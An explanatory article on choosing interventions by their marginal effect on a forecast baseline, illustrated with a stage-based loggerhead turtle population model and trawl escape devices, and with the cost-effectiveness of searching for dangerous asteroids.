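# Choosing interventions by their marginal effect on a predicted future

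## What a marginal analysis of a predicted future involves

Marginal analysis of a predicted future is a method for choosing between actions. An analyst forecasts what will happen by default, estimates how much each of several small changes would improve that future, and prefers the change that adds the most value for its cost. Economists apply the method to carbon emissions and research budgets, conservation biologists to animal populations, charities to health grants, and some philosophers to the whole future of humanity.

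### The five steps

The default path is the *baseline*: the course that the analyst expects events to take without the intervention. Other people go on working, spending and inventing along it, so it is rarely a flat line. A quantity followed over time, such as a population or a death rate, is a *trajectory*. The method then runs as follows:

1. Forecast the baseline.
2. Choose a measure of value.
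3. List small changes that somebody could actually make.
4. Estimate the difference that each change makes to the path, later years included.
5. Divide that difference by the cost.

Medical research provides an example, with illustrative figures from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a series of essays on research priorities for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. Suppose that investment in the field has grown by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy has risen by 0.6 months a year. The baseline is that both trends continue, the measure of value is healthy life expectancy, and the small change is an extra 1% on one year's budget. After a long run of 3% growth, total past spending is about 34 times the current annual budget, so a whole extra year's budget would raise the total by about 3%. A 3% increase has been adding 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy, so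 1% of a year's budget would add a hundredth of that, or a little over four hours per person.

The four-hour lead over the baseline halves about every 23 years, because other people's spending keeps growing and the field would have reached the same findings before long. The total effect is the area between the lines with and without the extra money. Dividing this area by the cost gives a figure to compare with other uses of the money. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord also uses the area between two lines to value a change to humanity's entire future.

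Governments do much the same when they appraise public spending. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British guidance on these appraisals, officials describe "business as usual", draw up a long list of options, cut it to a shortlist and weigh the social costs and benefits of what remains. Business as usual always stays on the shortlist as a benchmark, even when it fails the proposal's objectives. Officials also correct for optimism by raising their estimates of costs and durations and lowering those of benefits. They do not choose by the ratio of benefit to cost alone, because some benefits are hard to price and it matters who receives them.

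Step four depends on two more terms. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. If a laboratory finds a treatment in 2030 that a rival would have found in 2033, and the treatment is worth $10 million a year, the laboratory's counterfactual impact is $30 million, however many decades the treatment stays in use. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as the certainty of solving a tenth of it.

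### The return on the last dollar

*Average return* is total result divided by total effort. *Marginal return* is the extra result from one more unit of effort, given what people are already doing. If the first $1 million spent on a clinic saves 100 lives and the second saves 20, the average return is 60 lives per million and the marginal return on the second million is 20. If the decline continues, a donor considering a third million should expect it to save at most 20 lives, even though the average so far is 60. Economists call it *diminishing returns* when each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before.

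A marginal return is a slope, and calculus expresses it as a derivative. Let EV be the expected value of the world, W the work done on a problem and X the progress made on it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, write the marginal value of work as

dEV/dW = (dEV/dX) × (dX/dW)

The first factor is what a little more progress is worth. The second is how much progress a little more work buys.

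It follows that a budget is well divided when the last dollar earns the same return in every project that receives money. If the last dollar earns 5 in one project and 3 in another, moving a dollar from the second to the first gains about 2, and further moves add to the gain until diminishing returns make the two rates equal. A project whose first dollar would earn less than this common rate gets nothing. Hansen and Sargent give the general form in *Representing and Decomposing Marginal Valuations*: no small change improves an optimal policy, and when a policy is not optimal, the marginal values indicate which way to change it. The rule requires diminishing returns. If returns increase, the split that equalizes marginal returns can be the worst one available, and the money does more good in a single project.

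Inputs often come in different units, such as dollars, staff or survival rates, and *elasticity* lets analysts compare their effects. It is the percentage change in an outcome caused by a one percent change in one input. If 1% more funding cuts deaths by 0.2%, the elasticity of deaths with respect to funding is −0.2.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Few people can guess directly what another dollar would do for global health or for fusion research. A common shortcut splits the question into three easier ones. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project for finding good uses of charitable money, and Cotton-Barratt produced the quantitative version in late 2014. That version is a product of three ratios:

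(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The ratios are *scale*, *tractability* (80,000 Hours prefers "solvability") and *neglectedness*. Multiplying them cancels the middle units and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose each percent of a problem solved is worth $100 million, 1% more resources would solve 0.05% of it, and people now spend $20 million a year on it. A 1% increase costs $200,000 and does $5 million of good, or $25 per dollar. If people were already spending $200 million a year, with the other two ratios unchanged, each extra dollar would do $2.50 of good.

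The terms cancel only if all three ratios describe the same problem. *ITN 201*, a guide to the errors in such estimates, warns against using a broad version of the problem for scale and a narrow one for neglectedness, which inflates the result. Multiplying the averages of uncertain factors can also mislead. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be important but hopeless (10 for scale, 0 for tractability) or trivial but easy (0 and 10). Each factor averages 5, so multiplying the averages gives 25, but the true product is zero in both cases. MacAskill and colleagues make this point about a different set of factors, but it holds for any product of uncertain quantities.

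80,000 Hours' scores imply that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, but the organisation does not believe the difference is that large. A very high score may be a mistake. Neglect is a good sign only when other people have avoided the problem for bad reasons.

### Why each doubling may buy the same progress

The three ratios fit best with logarithmic diminishing returns, where every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. If progress is X = a ln W, where W is the resources spent, the slope is a/W, so the marginal return is inversely proportional to the resources already spent. Going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, and a dollar added at $1 million does a hundred times as much as a dollar added at $100 million. With linear returns, as when a crew hauls away rubbish load by load,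 the next worker achieves as much as the average one, so neglectedness is no reason to favor a problem. MacAskill and colleagues therefore offer leverage as a substitute for neglectedness, defined as how much easier progress is at the present margin than on average over the whole problem.

Ignorance supplies one argument for the logarithm. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem that gives way completely once a certain sum has gone into it, and not at all before. Nobody knows the sum, even to the nearest power of ten. If an analyst spreads belief evenly across the orders of magnitude between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

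ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

With bounds of $1 million and $1 billion, each doubling of spending adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, anywhere in the range. If z dollars have been spent without success and y is the upper bound, the chance that the next dollar succeeds is 1 ÷ (z ln(y/z)), which still includes the factor 1/z. The model fails when people know more than it assumes, for instance when part of the task has a fixed and predictable cost.

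The historical evidence for logarithmic returns is looser. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would imply. American drug approvals follow the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this may be partly due to other factors. Counts of leading contributors fit a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones, so extra effort in new fields may yield more than the logarithmic formula implies. The benefit of private income follows a roughly similar pattern. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* assumes an elasticity of 1.0, which matches the logarithmic case: the benefit of an extra pound falls by 1% when income rises by 1%. Some published estimates are as high as 1.3 and 1.5.

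If returns are logarithmic, tractability cannot vary very much, and it varies far less than scale and neglectedness do. If doubling the resources spent on one problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to get as far. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved after one doubling. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) concludes that the tractability of problems that look at all tractable often lies within about a hundredfold range.

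*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) combines this with what would happen otherwise. Research that nobody does now usually gets done later, so the gain from doing it now is an earlier solution. An extra dollar is worth kB/z, where k is tractability, B is the benefit of having the answer a year sooner, and z is spending to date. These terms correspond to the three factors of tractability, importance and neglectedness, although Cotton-Barratt did not set out to derive them. A sole funder who could earn interest by waiting should keep funding the research until kB/z falls to the interest rate. This is the equal-return rule applied to spending this year and next.

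A variant for problems with many funders gives a quick estimate for nuclear fusion. The inputs are $5 billion of annual spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. The return is (0.5 × 1,000) ÷ (5 × ln 100), or about $22 per dollar. The hundredfold increase is the most speculative input, but it affects the result least because the formula uses only its logarithm.Raising it to ten-thousandfold still gives a return of about $11. An error in the benefit changes the return by the same proportion.

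### From economics to the far future

Economists began to reason systematically from the value of one more unit in the 1870s. By 1920 Arthur Pigou was asking when an additional investment is worth more, or less, to society than to the investor. Current versions of this analysis handle time and uncertainty more carefully. In *Stochastic responses and marginal valuation*, Hansen and Souganidis (2025) value a small change made today by tracing its expected effects through every later date and discounting them. Their method doesn't require the starting policy to be a good one, and it allows the analyst to distrust the probabilities as well as the forecast. The social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of emissions, is a familiar example of this kind of value.

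The application to humanity's whole future draws most on Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argued that the general trajectory of our descendants over millions of years or longer matters most in expectation. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill cite the thesis as a precedent, along with 2003 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

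Beckstead separated speeding up development from changing its direction. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison mostly made it arrive sooner. A change is *contingent* if it would never have happened without the action. The exact text of the US Constitution is more likely to be contingent than the light bulb. *Persistence* is how long a difference lasts before the world returns to its baseline. *Lock-in* is a state of values, institutions or resources that lasts for a very long time once reached. An *existential catastrophe* is an event, such as extinction, that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

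These distinctions explain why one person may be able to make only a small change, though possibly to something enormous. Most inventions would have arrived anyway, most differences fade, and later generations can usually fix the problems that remain. A 1% risk of existential catastrophe lowers the expected value of the future by about 1%, so reducing the risk by one in a million raises that value by roughly one millionth. Beckstead considers that large enough to matter. If the future would otherwise hold a trillion lives, it is equivalent to a million of them. But the number of lives and the reduction in risk are both guesses, and nobody can observe a one-in-a-million change in such a risk.

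### Where the method can break

The method has three weak points: the baseline, the counterfactual and the assumption of smoothness.

An analyst who understands an action perfectly will still misjudge its value if the baseline is wrong. In the medical example, about 5% of the original lead remains after a century if funding grows at 3% a year, but about a quarter remains if annual funding stays flat. The only difference between the two cases is the forecast of other people's budgets. Analysts can guard against this error by calculating what HM Treasury calls switching values, meaning how far an assumption would have to move before an option stopped being good value.

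The counterfactual will be wrong if it ignores how other people respond to the action. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that other funders won't respond, which Cotton-Barratt describes as an approximation that could be wrong in either direction. New money may attract more by showing that a field is worthwhile, or it may lead other funders to leave. If a gift of $1 million prompts them to withdraw $600,000, the field gains only $400,000, though the withdrawn money may do some good elsewhere.

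The least visible assumption is that effects change smoothly with spending. A derivative describes a curve close to one point, so the return on the next $1 million is a poor guide to the return on the next $1 billion. Some effects also come all at once, at a threshold, so a small increase in spending usually achieves nothing and very occasionally produces the whole effect. When the threshold's location is very uncertain, the expected effect rises gradually with spending, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of research, but it jumps at the threshold once the location is known. For example, nobody expects a second million dollars to deliver a vaccine against a new pandemic, because making and distributing doses for billions of people plainly costs far more.

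## Loggerhead turtles: protecting eggs or protecting young adults

In the 1980s, nearly everyone working to save sea turtles in the southeastern United States was protecting eggs. Nests lie on open beaches, where people can find them, keep raccoons away and count the hatchlings. But after 20 or even 30 years of this work on some beaches, researchers had not seen the increase in nesting turtles they expected. *A Stage-Based Population Model for Loggerhead Sea Turtles and Implications for Conservation* (Crouse, Crowder and Caswell, 1987) found that the population would respond least to better survival of eggs, and that saving larger juveniles from drowning in shrimp nets might do far more. American shrimp boats later had to fit escape hatches for turtles, and nest counts since 1989 allow a rough check on the analysis.

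### The population model

Nobody could tell a wild sea turtle's exact age, so Crouse and colleagues sorted loggerheads into seven stages, mainly by size. They took their survival and egg figures from a life table by the biologist Nathaniel Frazer, who relied mostly on a 20-year project on Little Cumberland Island, Georgia.

The model is a matrix, a grid of numbers. Each entry gives either the share of one stage that will be alive in a particular stage a year later or the number of eggs a stage lays. Of the large juveniles, for example, 66.1% survive the year and stay in that stage, 1.5% survive and become subadults, and the rest die. Multiplying the grid by this year's head count in each stage gives next year's.

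After many repetitions, the share of turtles in each stage becomes constant, and the number in every stage then changes by the same factor each year, the growth rate λ. The population grows if λ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The baseline λ for these turtles was 0.945, a loss of 5.5% a year, which halves the population about every 12 years.

| Stage | Approximate age | Annual survival | Eggs per year | Share of population (%) | Reproductive value |
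|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs and hatchlings | under 1 | 0.6747 | 0 | 20.65 | 1.00 |
| Small juveniles | 1–7 | 0.7857 | 0 | 66.98 | 1.40 |
| Large juveniles | 8–15 | 0.6758 | 0 | 11.46 | 6.00 |
| Subadults | 16–21 | 0.7425 | 0 | 0.66 | 115.85 |
| First-time breeders | 22 | 0.8091 | 127 | 0.04 | 568.78 |
| Breeders a year later | 23 | 0.8091 | 4 | 0.03 | 507.37 |
| Mature breeders | 24–54 | 0.8091 | 80 | 0.18 | 587.67 |

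Each life stage's share of the population is its share once the proportions have settled. Reproductive value is a turtle's expected contribution to future population growth, relative to that of an egg. Some biologists wanted to protect adults first because a mature breeder has almost 600 times the reproductive value of an egg, but adults make up only a quarter of one percent of the population.

### One elasticity, worked through

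The elasticity of λ, the percentage change in λ caused by a 1% change in one entry of the grid, takes both columns into account. For an entry a that carries turtles from stage j to stage i, it is

e = (a ÷ λ) × (vᵢ × wⱼ) ÷ S

Here v is reproductive value, w is the share of the population, and S is the sum of v × w over all seven stages, which comes to about 403.4.

First-year survival is a single entry, 0.6747, which carries turtles from the egg stage (w = 20.65) to the small-juvenile stage (v = 1.40). Its elasticity is

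(0.6747 ÷ 0.945) × (1.40 × 20.65) ÷ 403.4 ≈ 0.051

If 1% more eggs and hatchlings survive, λ rises by about 0.05%, from 0.9450 to 0.9455.

The annual survival of large juveniles affects two entries, the share that stays in the stage (elasticity 0.119) and the share that moves up (0.051). Under the paper's formulas, 1% more annual survival raises the first by about 0.88% and the second by about 6.3%. The second increase is larger because a turtle must survive eight dangerous years in a row to become a subadult, so a small gain in each year compounds. The combined elasticity is 0.88 × 0.119 + 6.3 × 0.051, or about 0.43. A given percentage improvement in large-juvenile survival therefore raises population growth roughly eight times as much as the same improvement in first-year survival.

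### Perfect eggs or slightly safer juveniles

Crouse and colleagues also reran the model with large changes. Even when every egg and hatchling in the model survived its first year, which no beach patrol could achieve, the population still shrank by about 3.5% a year. To reverse the decline through egg production alone, turtles would have had to more than double it. Raising the survival of large juveniles by 14%, from 67.6% to 77%, was enough to hold the population steady. Survival would have had to rise by 16% for small juveniles, 17% for mature breeders or 18.5% for subadults to have the same effect.

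The harm from lower survival differs just as much between stages. In a population that started with 500,000 turtles, 1,277 of them adult females, halving the survival of large juveniles left fewer than one adult female after 40 years, while halving first-year survival left more than 52.

These results strengthened the case for the turtle excluder device, an escape hatch that fits into an existing trawl net. Federal fisheries staff regarded drowning in trawls as the main cause of death among juvenile and adult turtles in the region. Most of the dead and dying turtles that washed ashore in North Carolina between 1981 and 1983 were 50 to 80 cm long, close to the size range of large juveniles. In one simulation, Crouse and colleagues raised survival to levels the devices might achieve, 80% for large juveniles and subadults and 85% for adults. The population grew by about 2% a year even when they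 also halved first-year survival.

The federal government issued its first rules on the devices in 1987, the year the paper came out, so the analysis supported a policy already under way. The rules covered offshore waters from North Carolina to Texas between May and August. Challenges in court and in Congress delayed enforcement until September 1989. A National Academy of Sciences panel endorsed the paper's findings in 1990 and recommended the devices in most waters at most times of year. In December 1992 the government made the offshore rules year-round and gave inshore boats until December 1994 to comply.

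### A forecast that could fail

In *Predicting the Impact of Turtle Excluder Devices on Loggerhead Sea Turtle Populations*, Crowder, Crouse and colleagues (1994) then forecast the effect of the rules. They didn't know what share of turtle deaths trawling caused, so they borrowed survival rates from Heron Island in Australia, where loggerheads seldom meet trawlers. There, 83% of large juveniles survived each year. They attributed the gap between the Australian and American rates to trawling and assumed that the seasonal offshore rules would close two-thirds of that gap. Under this assumption, about 78% of large juveniles would survive each year, and deaths in the three older stages would fall by 35%.

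The population in the model then grew by 3.6% a year and took about 70 years to increase tenfold. With devices in all waters all year, and good compliance, the tenfold increase took about half that time. Crowder and colleagues called such forecasts risky, but wanted to state an expectation that managers could later compare with the outcome.

Counts of dead turtles on beaches provided an early test of the devices. In South Carolina, strandings in 1990 and 1991 were 37% lower than predicted from earlier years, and a separate analysis by Royle and Crowder (1994) estimated that the devices reduced strandings by roughly 44%. When the seasonal requirement lapsed on 1 September 1990, strandings immediately jumped, which had never happened in the fall before. This is good evidence that the devices prevented deaths, because little else about the sea or the turtles is likely to have changed on that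 date.

### Nesting since 1989

Georgia's results look like a success. The yearly counts in *Loggerhead Nesting Season Starts in Georgia*, from the state's Department of Natural Resources, average 965 nests for 1989–1998, 1,112 for 1999–2008 and 2,828 for 2016–2025. *Peek inside Georgia's record-setting sea turtle nesting season* (Landers, 2026) reports a new high of 4,292. Counts vary widely from year to year. For example, the state's biologists expected a surge in 2025, but the count was 1,879 nests, the fewest since 2018.

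The forecast of 3.6% annual growth assumed seasonal offshore rules, but the government soon adopted much wider ones, under which the model implied growth of nearly 7% a year. The department puts long-run growth at about 4% a year, so Georgia's turtles have recovered at little more than half the predicted pace.

Florida matters much more, with about 103,000 loggerhead nests a year, but it shows no clear recovery. According to the state wildlife commission's *Index Nesting Beach Survey Totals (1989-2025)*, nests on a standard set of beaches increased until 1998, fell to 28,876 in 2007, the lowest count in the series, and then rose again, reaching 71,009 in 2023. The overall trend since 1989 is flat. Crowder and colleagues had predicted a roughly similar pattern. They expected an early rise, then a leveling off or slight decline 10 to 15 years after the devices came in, when the small generations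 born before the rules reached breeding age, and another rise after 25 to 30 years. Florida's decline was larger than they predicted, and the second rise came earlier.

Nest counts are also an imperfect measure of the number of turtles. A female usually lays several clutches in a season and then skips one or more years, so the count can change while the number of females does not. In *Conservation implications of sea turtle nesting trends* (2019), Ceriani, Casale and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty in 30 years of Florida data and found no evidence that the number of breeding females had risen or fallen. FWC's *Trends in Sea Turtle Nesting in Florida* adds that two small groups within the state did increase, but the two groups that lay about 82% of the state's nests did not.

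### How much credit the devices deserve

A flat trend could still be a large achievement if the population would otherwise have collapsed. Researchers had seen a decline of 5% a year on Little Cumberland Island, and thirty years at that rate would remove almost four-fifths of a population. But that rate comes from a single island. Georgia's statewide surveys and Florida's standard counts both began in 1989, the year enforcement started, so neither series includes a period before the devices for comparison.

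Other protections were in place at the same time. Georgia's network of about 200 volunteers, researchers and agency staff patrols the beaches daily, puts screens over nests and helps control predators. Georgia DNR's *Sea Turtle Nesting Is Booming* (summer 2026) credits the recovery to conservation efforts and gives nest protection as its example.

The timing of the earlier part of Georgia's increase fits the devices better than it fits nest protection. The department says that females first breed at 30 to 35, so a hatchling from a nest protected in 1989 would not return to lay eggs until about 2019. Georgia passed 2,000 nests in 2012 and 3,000 in 2016, early enough to rule out turtles saved as eggs under the statewide program but not juveniles that escaped from trawls in the 1990s. Older nest protection on particular islands may also have contributed. The two explanations are much harder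 to separate for the record years since 2019.

Florida's turtles lived under the same federal rules, so something else must have held them back or hidden their recovery. In *Atlantic Loggerheads*, Witherington, Bolten and colleagues point to deaths on longlines and in other fishing gear, collisions with boats, and slower growth since the late 1990s, which keeps turtles in the dangerous juvenile stages for longer. *Historical versus Contemporary Climate Forcing on the Annual Nesting Variability* also links the nest counts to climate cycles. Meanwhile, green turtle nests on the same Florida beaches increased about eightyfold. The devices very probably saved many loggerheads and account for part of Georgia's recovery, but nobody can say how much.

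### An elasticity is not a return per dollar

The two turtle models rank life stages by how strongly population growth responds to survival at each stage. Allocating a conservation budget also requires knowing how much survival a dollar buys at each stage, which elasticities don't measure. Suppose, for illustration, that spending $1 million on guarding nests would raise first-year survival by 20%, while spending it on enforcing the shrimp-net rules would raise large-juvenile survival by 2%. Guarding nests would add about 1.0% to λ (20 × 0.051) and enforcement about 0.9% (2 × 0.43). Guarding nests would then be the slightly better use of the money, even though the elasticity for first-year survival is about one-eighth of that for large-juvenile survival.

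The room for improvement also differs between the two stages. Large-juvenile survival is 67.6%, so it can rise by at most 48% before reaching 100%. One study that Crouse and colleagues cite found that only 6% of eggs survived, and on a beach like that, nest screens and some predator control might multiply egg survival several times. Crouse and colleagues therefore advised managers to keep protecting nests, particularly where egg survival was consistently low.

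Raising survival by 1% means preventing about 2% of deaths among large juveniles but about 4% among adults, who die less often. Crowder and colleagues therefore also compared equal percentage cuts in deaths. Large juveniles were the only single stage at which halving deaths turned the population's decline into growth.

The devices may have been unusually cheap. They keep other large objects out of the net, which saves fuel, and a 1982 study found a small increase in the shrimp catch that made them profitable for larger vessels. But there were also years of legal disputes, and enforcement still costs money. The elasticities do not depend on any of these costs or savings.

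### Large changes and a changing model

An elasticity is a slope, so it can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of a large change. With an elasticity of 0.43, halving the survival of large juveniles should lower λ by about 21%, to roughly 0.74. When Crouse and colleagues ran the full model, λ fell only to 0.82. About 81% of existing adults survive each year no matter how few young turtles replace them, so the long-run growth rate cannot fall much below that level.

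Cutting deaths by 35% across three stages is too large a change to estimate reliably by multiplying elasticities, so Crowder and colleagues recalculated the whole population. They still had to assume that other causes of death would stay the same. If turtles that escape the trawls die on longlines, or if the growing population makes food scarce, the recovery will be slower than the model predicts.

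The 1987 model's estimate of the age of first breeding has proved to be a serious weakness. It was 22, far below the department's present figure of 30 to 35, and changing it by only three years was almost enough to halt the predicted decline. Later breeding makes any forecast of recovery more pessimistic, but it strengthens the case for protecting juveniles because they spend more years at risk. The ranking of stages can therefore be right even when the predicted growth rate is wrong.

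But the ranking may not apply to other populations. *Using an individual-based model for assessment of sea turtle population viability*, a simulation based on Mediterranean loggerheads, found that the population's survival depended most on egg production and on young turtles in the open sea. Shrimp trawls close to shore would kill few turtles of that age.

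## The search for dangerous asteroids: the first dollar and the next one

By 2012, astronomers had found nearly all of the largest asteroids that pass close to Earth, at a cost of about $71 million. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that this search did far more good per dollar than the best health charities. By the same method, a dollar spent finishing the search would do only about 1/1,700 as much good as a dollar spent on it so far.

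### What the early surveys found

In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a multi-decade program to find asteroids near Earth and check whether any will hit it. Astronomers photograph the sky repeatedly, pick out the points of light that move, and calculate their orbits. Congress told NASA to find 90% of the objects at least 1 km across, which could cause destruction worldwide. When the National Research Council published its *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*, the United States was the only country with an active government program of this kind.

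By 2012 the survey had tracked over 90% of the asteroids at least 1 km across and, in 99% of the sky, all those at least 10 km across. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) gives a similar early cost but puts total spending to date at about $600 million and the share of kilometer-sized asteroids tracked at over 95%. Spending had risen more than eightfold, while the share tracked had risen by about five percentage points, though the later searches also found many smaller asteroids.

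Before the surveys, scientists had to estimate the danger from the record of past impacts. That record implies a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century that an asteroid 1 to 10 km across will hit Earth, and about 1 in 1.5 million for anything larger. Astronomers reduce this estimated risk a little each time they find an asteroid and calculate that it will miss Earth for the next century. If 1,000 asteroids shared the 1-in-5,000 risk equally, each would contribute 1 in 5 million, and ruling out 900 of them would leave a risk of 1 in 50,000. Ord estimates that the remaining risk is now 1 in 120,000 for the smaller class and 1 in 150 million for the larger, or about 4% and 1% of the original risks.

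Each asteroid cleared lowers the total risk by the same amount, but the next one costs more to find because fewer are left. If every $10 million sweep of the sky finds half of the asteroids still missing, the first sweep finds 50% of the original number and the eighth finds 0.4%. The eighth sweep therefore achieves 1/64 as much as the second. Under the usual formula, which assumes logarithmic returns, it would achieve about a fifth as much, so that formula can badly overestimate the value of further work on a nearly finished task.

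### The estimate for the first $71 million

Greaves and MacAskill count only asteroids at least 10 km across. Five steps reproduce their result:

1. Before the survey, the chance of such an impact within a century was about 1 in 1.5 million.
2. An impact would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, so the risk of extinction was 1 in 150 million.
3. With warning, people could try to deflect the asteroid or prepare bunkers and food, which would remove 5% of that risk. The survey therefore lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 3 billion.
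4. The cost was 710,000 lots of $100, so each $100 lowered the chance of extinction by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion.
5. Multiplying by the number of future lives gives the expected number saved per $100.

"Saved" here mostly means that future people get to exist, and the estimate assumes that their lives will be good on average. The number of future people is by far the most uncertain input. The main estimate is 10²⁴, which gives some weight to settling space and to conscious computers. At that figure, $100 saves 500 million lives. With a low estimate of 10¹⁸, $100 saves 500 lives. The most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, corresponds to 10 billion people per century living on Earth for a million years. At that figure, $100 saves 0.05 lives, or one life for about $2,000. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so even then the survey saves lives at about half the cost.

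Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes the estimate as "just fourteen cents per life saved", but the calculation does not give that figure. Dividing $71 million by 500 million lives gives 14 cents, so Thorstad probably mistook the lives saved per $100 for the lives saved by the whole survey. The correct cost per life saved is 0.00002 cents on the main estimate, 20 cents on the low one and about $2,000 on the most cautious.

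A second figure has a similar problem. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad considers asteroids over 1 km across, which strike about once in 6,000 centuries, and supposes a one-in-a-million chance that an impact would end humanity. Assuming 10¹³ future lives and a $70 million survey, Thorstad calculates a cost of about $7 per life. But these inputs give only about 1,700 lives, or $42,000 each. The $7 figure leaves out the chance of an impact. Mistakes of this size are easy to miss because nobody knows roughly what the answer should be.

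Thorstad thinks most estimates of this kind neglect the other ways humanity might die out, but still regards the survey as an unusually favorable case. Scientists have evidence from past impacts, and astronomers have a good record of predicting the distant future.

The estimate also attributes a century of lower risk to the survey. If other astronomers would have found the same asteroids 20 years later, the survey's counterfactual impact is 20 years of lower risk, about a fifth as much. On the most cautious population estimate, the cost per life would then be about $10,000, and malaria nets would save more lives per dollar.

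### What finishing the search would buy

Newberry suggests that astronomers could find the remaining large asteroids for about $1.2 billion. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as an upper limit and repeat the calculation.

| | Survey to 2012 | Finishing the search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 10 km impact in a century | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million |
| Chance of extinction after an impact | 1% | 1% |
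| Share of that risk removed by warning | 5% | 5% |
| Cost | $71 million | $1.2 billion |
| Lives saved per $100, if 10²⁴ are to come | 500 million | 300,000 |
| Lives saved per $100, if 10¹⁸ are to come | 500 | 0.3 |
| Lives saved per $100, if 10¹⁴ are to come | 0.05 | 0.00003 |

Lives saved per dollar fall 1,700-fold because the remaining risk is a hundredth of what it was and removing it costs 17 times as much. The most speculative inputs are the chance of extinction, the benefit of warning and the number of future lives. These are the same in both columns, so they don't change the ratio, but they do affect whether further searching is worth the money. Malaria nets save 0.025 lives per $100, and further searching still saves more than that under the two larger population estimates. Under the most cautious estimate, saving a life by searching costs about $3.6 million, 900 times as much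 as with nets.

The return also falls steeply if only people alive at the time of an impact count. Newberry uses a 1992 NASA estimate that an asteroid 1 to 10 km across could kill a quarter of the world's population, or about 1.9 billion people. If warning prevents 5% of these deaths, the first $71 million saved lives for about $4,200 each, even allowing for the tenth of these asteroids that astronomers had not yet found. That is roughly what it costs to save a life with malaria nets. Spending $1.2 billion to remove the remaining 1-in-120,000 risk would cost about $1.5 million per life saved.

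Newberry's own figures for future work are much lower, at $75,000 per life for these asteroids and $1,800 when extinction is the concern. The $1,800 figure would make finishing the search cheaper per life than the search so far, which Newberry puts at $18,000 on the larger $600 million budget. But both figures for future work leave out the 5% chance that warning helps, and the extinction figure also leaves out the 1% chance that an impact kills everyone. Including these chances raises the figures to about $1.5 million and $3.6 million per life.

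The $1.2 billion is only an extrapolation from past spending, and it covers the entire remaining search, so the next million dollars may achieve more than the table implies and the last million much less. If current models of the asteroid population are right, astronomers have already found every kilometer-sized asteroid, so the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the models are wrong. Some of the money might therefore do more good if it were spent on testing the models.

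### A telescope for smaller asteroids

The next large sum is going mainly toward smaller asteroids. Astronomers already know most of the asteroids over 1 km across, and smaller ones dominate new discoveries, according to the European Space Agency's *Discovery Statistics* page, last updated in June 2025. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, partly to find objects that the Sun's glare hides from observatories on the ground. It should obtain detailed data on at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids 140 meters across or larger, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. An asteroid close to 140 meters across could devastate a region but would not threaten human survival.

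GAO lists the development cost as $1.23 billion. NASA plans to launch the telescope no earlier than September 2027. In October, NASA (2026) reported that the sunshade was ready and development was continuing.

If the telescope removed all the remaining risk from asteroids 1 to 10 km across, it would save about 790 lives in expectation over a century, or one for every $1.6 million. Government programs often value preventing a death at around $9 million, so saving about 137 lives would justify the mission's development cost. Reducing the risk from large asteroids alone might achieve that, and smaller ones add to the benefit. But to save lives as cheaply as malaria nets do, the telescope would have to save more than 300,000.

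These figures describe the whole mission, but a government deciding today whether to complete it should ignore the money already spent, because canceling would not bring it back. If a third of the cost remained, finishing the telescope would do three times as much good per dollar as these figures suggest. GAO found that the project was within its budget but short of reserves, and that detector faults and problems at a test facility were using up time in its schedule. Adding a million dollars to the budget would therefore probably reduce the chance of delay but not help the telescope find more asteroids.

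The search could also target comets. Newberry estimates that they pose about as much risk as the remaining kilometer-sized asteroids, but comets are harder to find because they spend little time near the Sun.

### Finding an asteroid and stopping it

Finding an asteroid lowers the estimated risk at once but doesn't change the asteroid's path. An asteroid that will hit Earth this century is already on its way, whether or not anyone has seen it. Newberry therefore values the survey as information, by asking how much people should have paid to learn its results. For asteroids of 1 to 10 km, there was a 4,999-in-5,000 chance that none was on course to hit Earth, in which case the survey would prevent no deaths. All of the expected benefit came from the 1-in-5,000 chance that at least one was, and depended on people being able to act on the warning. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*,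 applies the expected value of perfect information, a standard tool of decision analysis, to the same kind of problem.

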